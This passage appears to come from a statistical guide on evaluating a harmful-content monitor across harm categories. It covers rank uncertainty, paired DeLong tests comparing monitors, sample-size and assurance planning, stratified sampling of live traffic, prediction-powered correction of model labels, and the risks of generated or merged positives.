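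Goldstein and Spiegelhalter saw a similar effect in teenage conception rates across Scottish health boards. A hierarchical model made the estimated rate for each board more accurate, but it also moved the estimates closer together, which made the ranks more uncertain.

If rank 1 is best, a category's average rank is one plus the sum of the probabilities that each other category is better. *Ranking and Selection from Pairwise Comparisons* (2021) credits Laird and Louis with showing that this posterior mean rank minimises the expected squared error in the ranks. Biological harm has the highest observed AUC, but its average rank is only 3.8.

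We can compute a confidence interval for a category's rank without assuming a prior distribution for the true AUCs. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, start with intervals for the differences between categories, widened so that all of them contain the true differences at once 95% of the time. If two of the eight categories are significantly better than harassment and one is significantly worse, the interval for harassment's rank runs from third to seventh. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) shows that Tukey's procedure, a standard method for comparing all pairs of averages, also yields intervals for all the ranks at once.

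In the running example, no pair of categories differs significantly after correction, so all eight rank intervals run from first to eighth. No single pairwise comparison is strong enough to exclude any category from any rank, but this doesn't mean that self-harm is as likely to be worst as trafficking. The theory behind these intervals also assumes large samples, and categories with five or eight positives fall far short of that.

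Ranks can be precise when there is enough data. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) found that conclusions about which countries do best and worst on international school tests are fairly robust to uncertainty. Ranks by social mobility were also precise for the 50 most populous US commuting zones (areas where people live and work), but became much less informative when the ranking included every zone or used smaller areas such as counties. A monitor's table is closer to the county rankings, since finer harm categories have fewer positives in each.

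Goldstein and Spiegelhalter recommend using rankings for screening and not for judging individual institutions. In a sample from a study of 325 schools and colleges, about two thirds of all possible pairs of institutions could not be separated, even after adjusting for the students' earlier exam results. The monitor's ranking can likewise be used to choose which categories to test further. Weapons, trafficking and harassment are the obvious choices, because there is more than an 80% chance that one of them is the worst category.

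### Gaps that more data would not explain

Suppose that fraud and weapons each had 2,000 positives and their AUCs were still 0.93 and 0.84. The gap would be well beyond chance, but it could have several causes. For example, the fraud requests might have come from a simple template, while red-teamers carefully disguised the weapons requests. In that case, the monitor might do equally well on both categories if their requests were equally well disguised.

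Schools differ in their intake in much the same way. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter compared schools' average exam results with estimates adjusted for what students had achieved before they arrived. The two had a correlation of 0.59, so some schools with low raw averages did well after adjustment, and some with high averages did badly.

A tester can roughly adjust for difficulty by running a second monitor, such as a text monitor, on the same requests. If the second monitor's AUC also falls by 0.09 from fraud to weapons, the weapons examples are probably harder in general. If its AUC stays level, the weakness is more likely to be specific to the first monitor. Whatever the cause of the gap, the first monitor will miss more real weapons requests if they are as disguised as those in the test.

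AUCs can also differ between categories because they were computed with different negatives. The running example avoids this by using the same negatives for every category. If each category needs its own negatives that closely resemble its positives, the AUCs measure performance on different tasks, and ranking them makes little sense.

### Two monitors on the same category

When two monitors score the same examples, they face the same disguised requests and the same awkward negatives. A request that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so much of the sampling error cancels in the difference between their AUCs. If $r$ is the correlation between the two estimates, the variance of the difference is

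$$\mathrm{SE}_1^2+\mathrm{SE}_2^2-2r\,\mathrm{SE}_1\mathrm{SE}_2$$

*A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) introduced this correction for medical images, using a table to convert the correlation between ratings into the correlation between AUCs. DeLong and colleagues later estimated the covariance directly from the data, without assuming normal distributions.

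Their test is easy to follow with placement values. For each positive, subtract its placement value under one monitor from its value under the other. The mean of these differences is the difference in AUC. If $S_D^2$ is their sample variance and $S_E^2$ is the variance of the corresponding differences for the negatives, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{S_D^2}{n}+\frac{S_E^2}{m}}$$

With 1,000 negatives, the second term is usually small enough to ignore. Suppose the eight trafficking positives have these placement values under the current monitor and a proposed replacement:

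| Positive | Current monitor | Replacement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.93 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Mean | 0.790 | 0.855 | 0.065 |

If we treated the two AUCs as independent, the standard error of their difference would be 0.105, which is larger than the difference itself. But the two monitors' placement values have a correlation of 0.98, and the eight differences between them have a standard deviation of only 0.068, so the paired standard error is 0.024. We use a multiplier from the t distribution because there are only eight differences, which gives a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.12. The eight positives therefore provide reasonable evidence that one monitor is better than the other on trafficking,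 even though they could not show whether trafficking is detected less well than fraud.

The evidence is limited. The t distribution assumes that the differences are roughly normal. Six of the eight positives favour the replacement, one goes against it and one is tied. A sign test, which uses only these counts, gives a p-value of 0.13. The comparison also doesn't cover kinds of trafficking request missing from the eight positives.

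The correlation between two ROC curves can affect whether their AUCs differ significantly more than the size of the difference does. Robin and colleagues drew an ROC curve for a clinical scale used on 141 patients with bleeding around the brain, then smoothed it in several ways. One smoothed curve had an AUC 1.5 percentage points lower than the original, with a p-value below one in a million. Another was 2.4 points higher, with a p-value of 0.3. The larger difference was not significant because that curve was less closely correlated with the original.

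Pairing works less well for recall at a fixed threshold, where only the positives that one monitor catches and the other misses help compare them. Even if the same monitor catches all of these, five give a two-sided p-value of 0.06, and six are needed to get below 0.05. The five biological positives therefore can't show a difference in recall that is significant at the 0.05 level. AUC can't distinguish two monitors either if both rank all five positives above every negative, because both AUCs are then 1.

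### What the paired test assumes

*On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* explains that DeLong's test compares two already trained, fixed models on an independent test set. Cross-validation breaks this condition because the test scores come from several models trained on overlapping data. In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by training models on pairs of equally noisy copies of the same data, so that neither model had a real advantage. On one data set, DeLong's test at the 5% level found a difference 21% of the time under ten-fold cross-validation, and 77% when they repeated the cross-validation 30 times, which adds scores but no new examples.

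Pairing also doesn't remove bias that affects one monitor more than the other. If most of the trafficking positives came from conversations that the current monitor had flagged, the test set would contain few of the requests that only the replacement would catch. *Evaluating and comparing biomarkers* simulated a medical version of this problem, in which the sampling of patients was more closely related to one biomarker than to another. The estimated difference in AUC was biased, and DeLong's test rejected equality too often. In some settings, it rejected equality about as often for two equally good markers as for two that differed. A fair comparison needs positives from a source that doesn't depend on either monitor, or at least an equal search through the alarms of both.

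## How many positives are needed and how to get more from each label

Even a fair sample of positives may be too small to answer a tester's question. Testers can work out how many positives to collect by deciding how precise the estimate must be, then solving the variance formula for the number of positives.

### Sample sizes for an interval and for a gap

With many negatives, the variance of the AUC is close to $v/n$, where $v$ is the variance of the positives' placement values and $n$ is their number. A 95% interval that extends $h$ either side of the estimate therefore needs

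$$n=v\left(\frac{1.96}{h}\right)^2$$

positives. Under the exponential assumption, $v$ is $A^2(1-A)/(1+A)$, or 0.0426 at an AUC of 0.90. An interval of ±0.05 then takes 66 positives, ±0.10 takes 17 and ±0.02 takes 410. The figure of 66 depends on the shape of the scores. It falls to about 35 if the scores are normal with equal spread, and rises to 139 for a monitor that ranks each positive either above every negative or below them all.

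Showing that two categories differ takes many more. To have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a real gap significant at the 5% level, each category needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(v_1+v_2)}{(A_1-A_2)^2}$$

Distinguishing an AUC of 0.90 from one of 0.85 takes about 320 positives in each category, which is more than any of the eight categories has. Distinguishing 0.90 from 0.80 takes 90 in each.

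These requirements are much lower if one category is already well measured. If the true AUCs for fraud and trafficking are 0.93 and 0.79, the 120 fraud positives are enough, and 33 trafficking positives would give 80% power. Comparing two monitors on the same positives takes even fewer. In the earlier comparison of the current monitor with its replacement, the differences between their placement values had a standard deviation of 0.068, so about 17 positives would be enough to detect a gap of 0.05 between the monitors.

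All these figures count independent positives, so paraphrases and repeated attempts enter only through the effective number.

### Planning for assurance

A developer often wants to claim that the AUC is above some target. Shu and Zou choose a sample size based on "assurance", the chance that the interval's lower limit will exceed the target, given an expected true AUC. Planning only for the right average interval width gives about 50% assurance, because about half of all samples produce a lower limit below the planned one.

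Their formula works on the logit scale. With many negatives, the number of positives is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96+z}{\operatorname{logit}A-\operatorname{logit}A_0}\right)^2\frac{v}{A^2(1-A)^2}$$

where $A$ is the expected AUC, $A_0$ is the target, and $z$ is 0 for 50% assurance, 0.84 for 80% and 1.28 for 90%. Under the exponential assumption, the last fraction simplifies to $1/(1-A^2)$.

Suppose a developer expects an AUC of 0.90 on weapons and wants to claim at least 0.80. The two logits are 2.197 and 1.386, which differ by 0.811. For 80% assurance, the number of positives is

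$$\left(\frac{2.80}{0.811}\right)^2\times\frac{1}{0.19}=63$$

Reaching 50% assurance requires 31 positives, 80% requires 63, and 90% requires 85. The 20 weapons positives in the invented data set give about 35% assurance. Raising the target to 0.85 increases the number of positives needed for 80% assurance from 63 to 194.

Shu and Zou instead assume that scores are normally distributed. Their version gives 34 positives if the positive and negative scores are equally spread out, and 63 if the positives are twice as spread out as the negatives. In their simulations, sample sizes planned for 80% assurance at an AUC of 0.90 and a target of 0.80 achieved 84% to 87%, but these simulations used at most two negatives per positive.

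The plan is more sensitive to the expected AUC. With 63 positives, the chance of clearing 0.80 drops from 80% to about 52% if the true AUC is 0.87 instead of 0.90. A developer who takes the expected AUC from a small pilot that happened to overestimate it will therefore collect too few positives.

A developer can calculate exactly how many positives are needed to estimate recall at a fixed threshold. Suppose the true recall is 0.95 and the developer wants the lower Clopper–Pearson limit to be above 0.80.

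| Positives | Misses allowed | Chance of clearing 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0 | 42% |
| 26 | 1 | 62% |
| 34 | 2 | 76% |
| 41 | 3 | 85% |

With 17 positives, a single miss sinks the claim, and even a monitor this good will usually miss at least one.

### Dividing the labels between categories

If the tester can afford 100 more positives, the best way to divide them depends on the purpose of the test.

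For equal precision across categories, most of the 100 additional positives should go to the smallest ones. They would be enough to raise weapons, drugs, trafficking and biological harm to about 36 positives each. At the pooled AUC, this would lower the standard error for biological harm from 0.086 to 0.032, while adding all 100 to fraud would lower its standard error only from 0.018 to 0.013. Equal counts give equal precision only if the placement values are equally spread out in each category. Under the exponential assumption, a category with an AUC of 0.80 needs three times as many positives as one with an AUC of 0.95 for the same precision.

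If the aim is an overall score that weights each category by its share of harmful traffic, the variance is smallest when

$$n_k\propto\frac{p_k\sqrt{v_k}}{\sqrt{c_k}}$$

where $p_k$ is the category's share, $v_k$ the variance of its placement values and $c_k$ the cost of one positive. With equal costs and spreads, a category that makes up 1% of harmful traffic would get three or four of 350 positives. This allocation suits the overall score but leaves almost no evidence about the rare category.

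Finding the category that the monitor detects worst takes two rounds of labeling. The first round collects a modest number of positives in every category, and the second collects more in the categories that could plausibly be worst, which in the running example are weapons, trafficking and harassment. The second-round positives, used on their own, also give an estimate that isn't biased by having selected categories for their low first-round scores.

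### Sampling high-scoring traffic more heavily

Finding one positive in live traffic may take thousands of labels. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show that when a random sample is labeled, the variance of estimated recall is $R(1-R)/(N\varepsilon)$, where $R$ is recall, $N$ is the number of labels and $\varepsilon$ is the share of positives. At a recall of 0.90, a standard error of 0.05 requires 36 positives. If one conversation in 10,000 is positive, finding 36 takes about 360,000 labels.

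Stratified sampling divides the traffic into groups and samples some more heavily than others. *Surrogate-guided sampling designs for classification of rare outcomes from electronic medical records* (Tan and Heagerty, 2019) gives an example in which a condition affects 10% of patients. A readily available indicator, such as a diagnostic code, marks 40% of patients with the condition and 5% of patients without it. Sampling 250 marked and 250 unmarked patients yields an average of 134 cases, compared with 50 from 500 random patients.

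The same indicator would be almost useless for a harm found in one conversation in 10,000. Nearly all the conversations it marked would be false alarms, so 500 labels would yield about 0.2 positives. For rare harms, the indicator's false-alarm rate matters much more than its recall.

Oversampling marked cases biases the estimate unless the tester weights each example by $1/\pi_i$, where $\pi_i$ is its chance of selection. The weighted AUC is

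$$\hat A=\frac{\sum_i V_i/\pi_i}{\sum_i 1/\pi_i}$$

where the sums run over the positives, and the placement values $V_i$ come from negatives weighted in the same way.

Weighting removes most of the bias but can undo the gain in precision. In Tan and Heagerty's simulations, with 5% positives and a true AUC of 0.88, the weighted estimate was noticeably biased with fewer than about 150 labels. With more labels the bias disappeared, but a sample with equal numbers of marked and unmarked examples gave an AUC estimate about as variable as one from a random sample, even though it contained more positives. Using three marked examples for each unmarked one made the estimate more variable.

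Suppose a million conversations contain 100 trafficking requests, and the monitor flags 1,060 conversations, including 60 of the 100, so its true recall is 60%. The tester can label 10,000 conversations and chooses all the flagged ones plus a random 8,940 of the rest. Each request found in the random sample counts as about 112 missed requests. About 70% of the time, the sample contains none of the 40 missed requests, and the estimated recall is 100%. If it contains one, the estimate is 35%.

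Dividing the conversations into finer groups by monitor score helps. Suppose 30 of the 40 missed requests are among the 10,000 conversations that scored just below the threshold. If we label half of those conversations, we would find about 15 of the requests and count each one twice, which brings the usual estimate of recall down to 67%. But the other ten missed requests score like ordinary conversations, and with the remaining 3,940 labels we would find one of them only about 4% of the time. If we did find one, we would estimate recall at about 18%.

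Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system of this kind that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. Leaving out their factor for how often people viewed an item, the sampling weight is

$$s^{\gamma}+\epsilon$$

where $s$ is a risk score and the small constant $\epsilon$ gives every item some chance of selection. A larger $\gamma$ finds more violations but makes the weights more uneven. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest $\gamma$ that finds enough of them, and they monitor an effective sample size, $(\sum a_i)^2/\sum a_i^2$, where $a_i$ is the weight of item $i$ in the estimate. Applied to the positives in the trafficking example, the formula makes 60 requests with a weight of 1 and one with a weight of 112 worth about two equally weighted requests.

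### When only flagged traffic has labels

If the tester labels only the 1,060 flagged conversations, the 60 trafficking requests among them are consistent with any recall. Recall is 100% if the monitor missed no requests, 60% if it missed 40, and 10% if it missed 540. The labels would be identical in all three cases, so no statistical method can determine the recall from them. The AUC has the same problem, because the placement values of the missed requests are unknown.

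From flagged traffic, a tester can measure what share of alarms are correct, here 60 out of 1,060. The tester can also compare two monitors by labeling everything that either one flags. Each monitor's recall is the number of harmful requests it catches divided by the same unknown total, so if one catches 60 and the other 72, the second has 1.2 times the recall of the first.

Labelling a random sample of unflagged conversations gives only a loose upper limit on the number of missed requests. If none of 8,940 sampled conversations involves trafficking, the upper Clopper–Pearson limit is 0.041% of unflagged conversations. That allows up to 412 missed requests, so recall could still be as low as 13%.

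### Correcting cheap labels with trusted ones

A language model can label all million conversations, though with errors. Prediction-powered estimation uses a small random sample of trusted labels to measure the average error and subtract it. If $f_i$ is the model's label for conversation $i$ (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and $Y_i$ is the trusted label, the estimated share of harmful conversations is

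$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}}f_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{trusted}}(Y_i-f_i)$$

Suppose the model labels 3.0% of all traffic harmful. In a trusted sample of 2,000, it labels 66 harmful and the reviewers label 44 harmful. The correction is −22/2,000, or −1.1 points, so the estimate is 1.9%. The reviewers' labels alone would give 2.2%. The corrected estimate is lower because the model labels 3.3% of the sample harmful, compared with 3.0% of all traffic, which indicates that the sample contains slightly more harm than the traffic as a whole.

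Without the correction, intervals that treated the model's predictions as correct missed the true value in every application in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) showed that dividing the data into suitable strata and allocating the trusted labels sensibly among them can make the corrected intervals substantially narrower.

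Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, find that the proportion of trusted labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the model's labels and the trusted ones. For a rare harm, this is approximately the model's recall multiplied by the share of its positive labels that are correct. The next table applies their formulas to a model with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate.

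| Share of traffic that is harmful | Model's positive labels that are correct | Trusted labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 80% |
| 1% | 48% | 42% |
| 0.1% | 8% | 7% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The same labelling model removes the need for most of the trusted labels when a harm is common, but almost none of them when it is rare. False alarms distort the estimate even more when nobody corrects the model's labels. If 0.1% of traffic is harmful and the model has a 0.1% false-alarm rate, about half of its positive labels are wrong, which roughly doubles the measured share of harmful traffic. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune their labelling prompts mainly to reduce false alarms.

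### Prediction-powered estimates of the AUC

These formulas estimate a share or an average. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) extends the method to the Mann–Whitney test, which uses the same pairwise comparisons as the AUC. But Arawjo's test is for known groups, such as the users of two writing tools, whose scores come from an unreliable judge. A monitor's scores are known exactly, but it is uncertain which group each example belongs to. Arawjo's software also reports no statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels.

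Work on medical records comes closer. *ssROC* (Gao, Bonzel and colleagues, 2023), which builds on *Semi-Supervised Approaches to Efficient Evaluation of Model Prediction Performance* (2017), uses the labelled patients to estimate how likely a patient with a given score is to have a disease. It then computes the AUC on the unlabelled patients, counting each as a fraction of a positive. In simulations, this reduced the mean squared error of the AUC by a factor of about 1.3 for accurate scores and 1.1 for poor ones, so it saved only a modest number of labels. The labelled patients must be chosen at random, and there must be enough of them to estimate the probability of disease at each score. The smallest simulated sample had 75 labels, about 22 of them positive, and in the real data 17% to 68% of patients had the disease. *Efficient Evaluation of Prediction Rules in Semi-Supervised Settings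 under Stratified Sampling* (Gronsbell, Liu and colleagues, 2020) allows uneven sampling, but for two other measures of accuracy, not the AUC.

Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, report a much larger gain. They fit a mixture model to the scores of several classifiers, with one component for each class, using 20 to 100 labelled examples and 1,000 unlabelled ones. Across their tasks and metrics, which include the AUC, the error was 5.1 times smaller than with the labels alone. However, a thousand random conversations will usually contain no example of a harm that occurs once in 10,000. The component meant for the harmful class might then fit some other cluster, such as security questions.

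The AUC is the positives' total placement value divided by their number, so the tester can estimate it by applying a prediction-powered correction to both the total and the number. However, the correction can account for positives that the labelling model missed only if the trusted sample includes some of them. At a rate of 0.1%, 2,000 random labels contain two positives on average, and a model with 90% recall would miss one of those two only about a fifth of the time. None of these studies tested intervals for an AUC under such conditions.

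Choosing carefully which examples get trusted labels may help. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) pick examples to label one at a time, favouring those the model is unsure about, and update the model as labels arrive. Every remaining example keeps some chance of selection, and the estimate weights each label to account for that chance. Coverage was close to the stated level in most of their tests, but their first variance estimate was sometimes too small at limited budgets, so they had to add a correction. If the model is confidently wrong about disguised requests, the method would also select fewer of them for labelling.

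### Generated positives

A language model can turn five biological positives into 50 in a few minutes. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested using such generated examples for training, with spam as the positive class. They started with one to ten real emails and generated more until the set was two to 20 times its original size.

For the five best probes, doubling the set with generated emails worked best, raising the AUC by 0.026 and recall at a 1% false-alarm rate by about 10 percentage points. This was roughly as much as doubling the number of real emails. Averaged over all 13 probe designs, tripling the set worked best. At 10 and 20 times the original size, performance got worse, especially when there were very few real emails to start from. Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that the probes were learning the generator's style. Probes built on sparse autoencoder features, however, kept improving up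 to 20 times the original size, while probes that compare an email with the average of each class got much worse.

The experiment doesn't show whether generated examples are suitable for testing, because all the test emails were real. An unrealistic email can still be useful for training if it improves the probe, but test positives have to represent the requests the monitor will face, because the AUC is the average of their placement values. If generated requests are blunter than real ones, the measured AUC will be too high, and generating more of them won't correct it.

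Near-copies also barely raise the effective number of positives, and they can't reveal kinds of request that none of the originals represents.

A tester could check the generator on a category with plenty of real positives, such as fraud, by generating requests from five of the 120 positives and comparing the generated requests' placement values with those of the other 115. Agreement would be some evidence that the method works, though a generator that imitates fraud well may refuse to write biological requests or write them badly. Until the generator has been checked, generated positives are best used to look for weaknesses, and reported separately from real requests.

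### Merging categories

Merging categories requires no new labels. Weapons, drugs, trafficking and biological harm together have 45 positives and an AUC of 0.884, with a logit interval of 0.80 to 0.93. That interval is far narrower than the one for any of the four alone.

The merged score doesn't show how well the monitor detects each category. If the monitor did no better than chance on trafficking, and the other three categories kept their observed AUCs, the merged AUC would be 0.83, still inside that interval. The merged score also depends on the mix of positives. The 20 weapons and 12 drugs positives have a combined AUC of 0.889, but equal numbers of each would give 0.905 with the same monitor. For the merged score to reflect real traffic, the tester has to weight each category by its share of that traffic.

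Merging categories makes most sense when they are narrow, call for the same response and contain similar requests, such as two types of investment fraud. Biological harm and drugs may both be short of positives, but a developer deciding whether the monitor is good enough for biological requests learns little from a merged score based mostly on drug requests. The tester should decide whether to merge before seeing the scores, because afterwards it is easy to hide a weak category inside a strong one.
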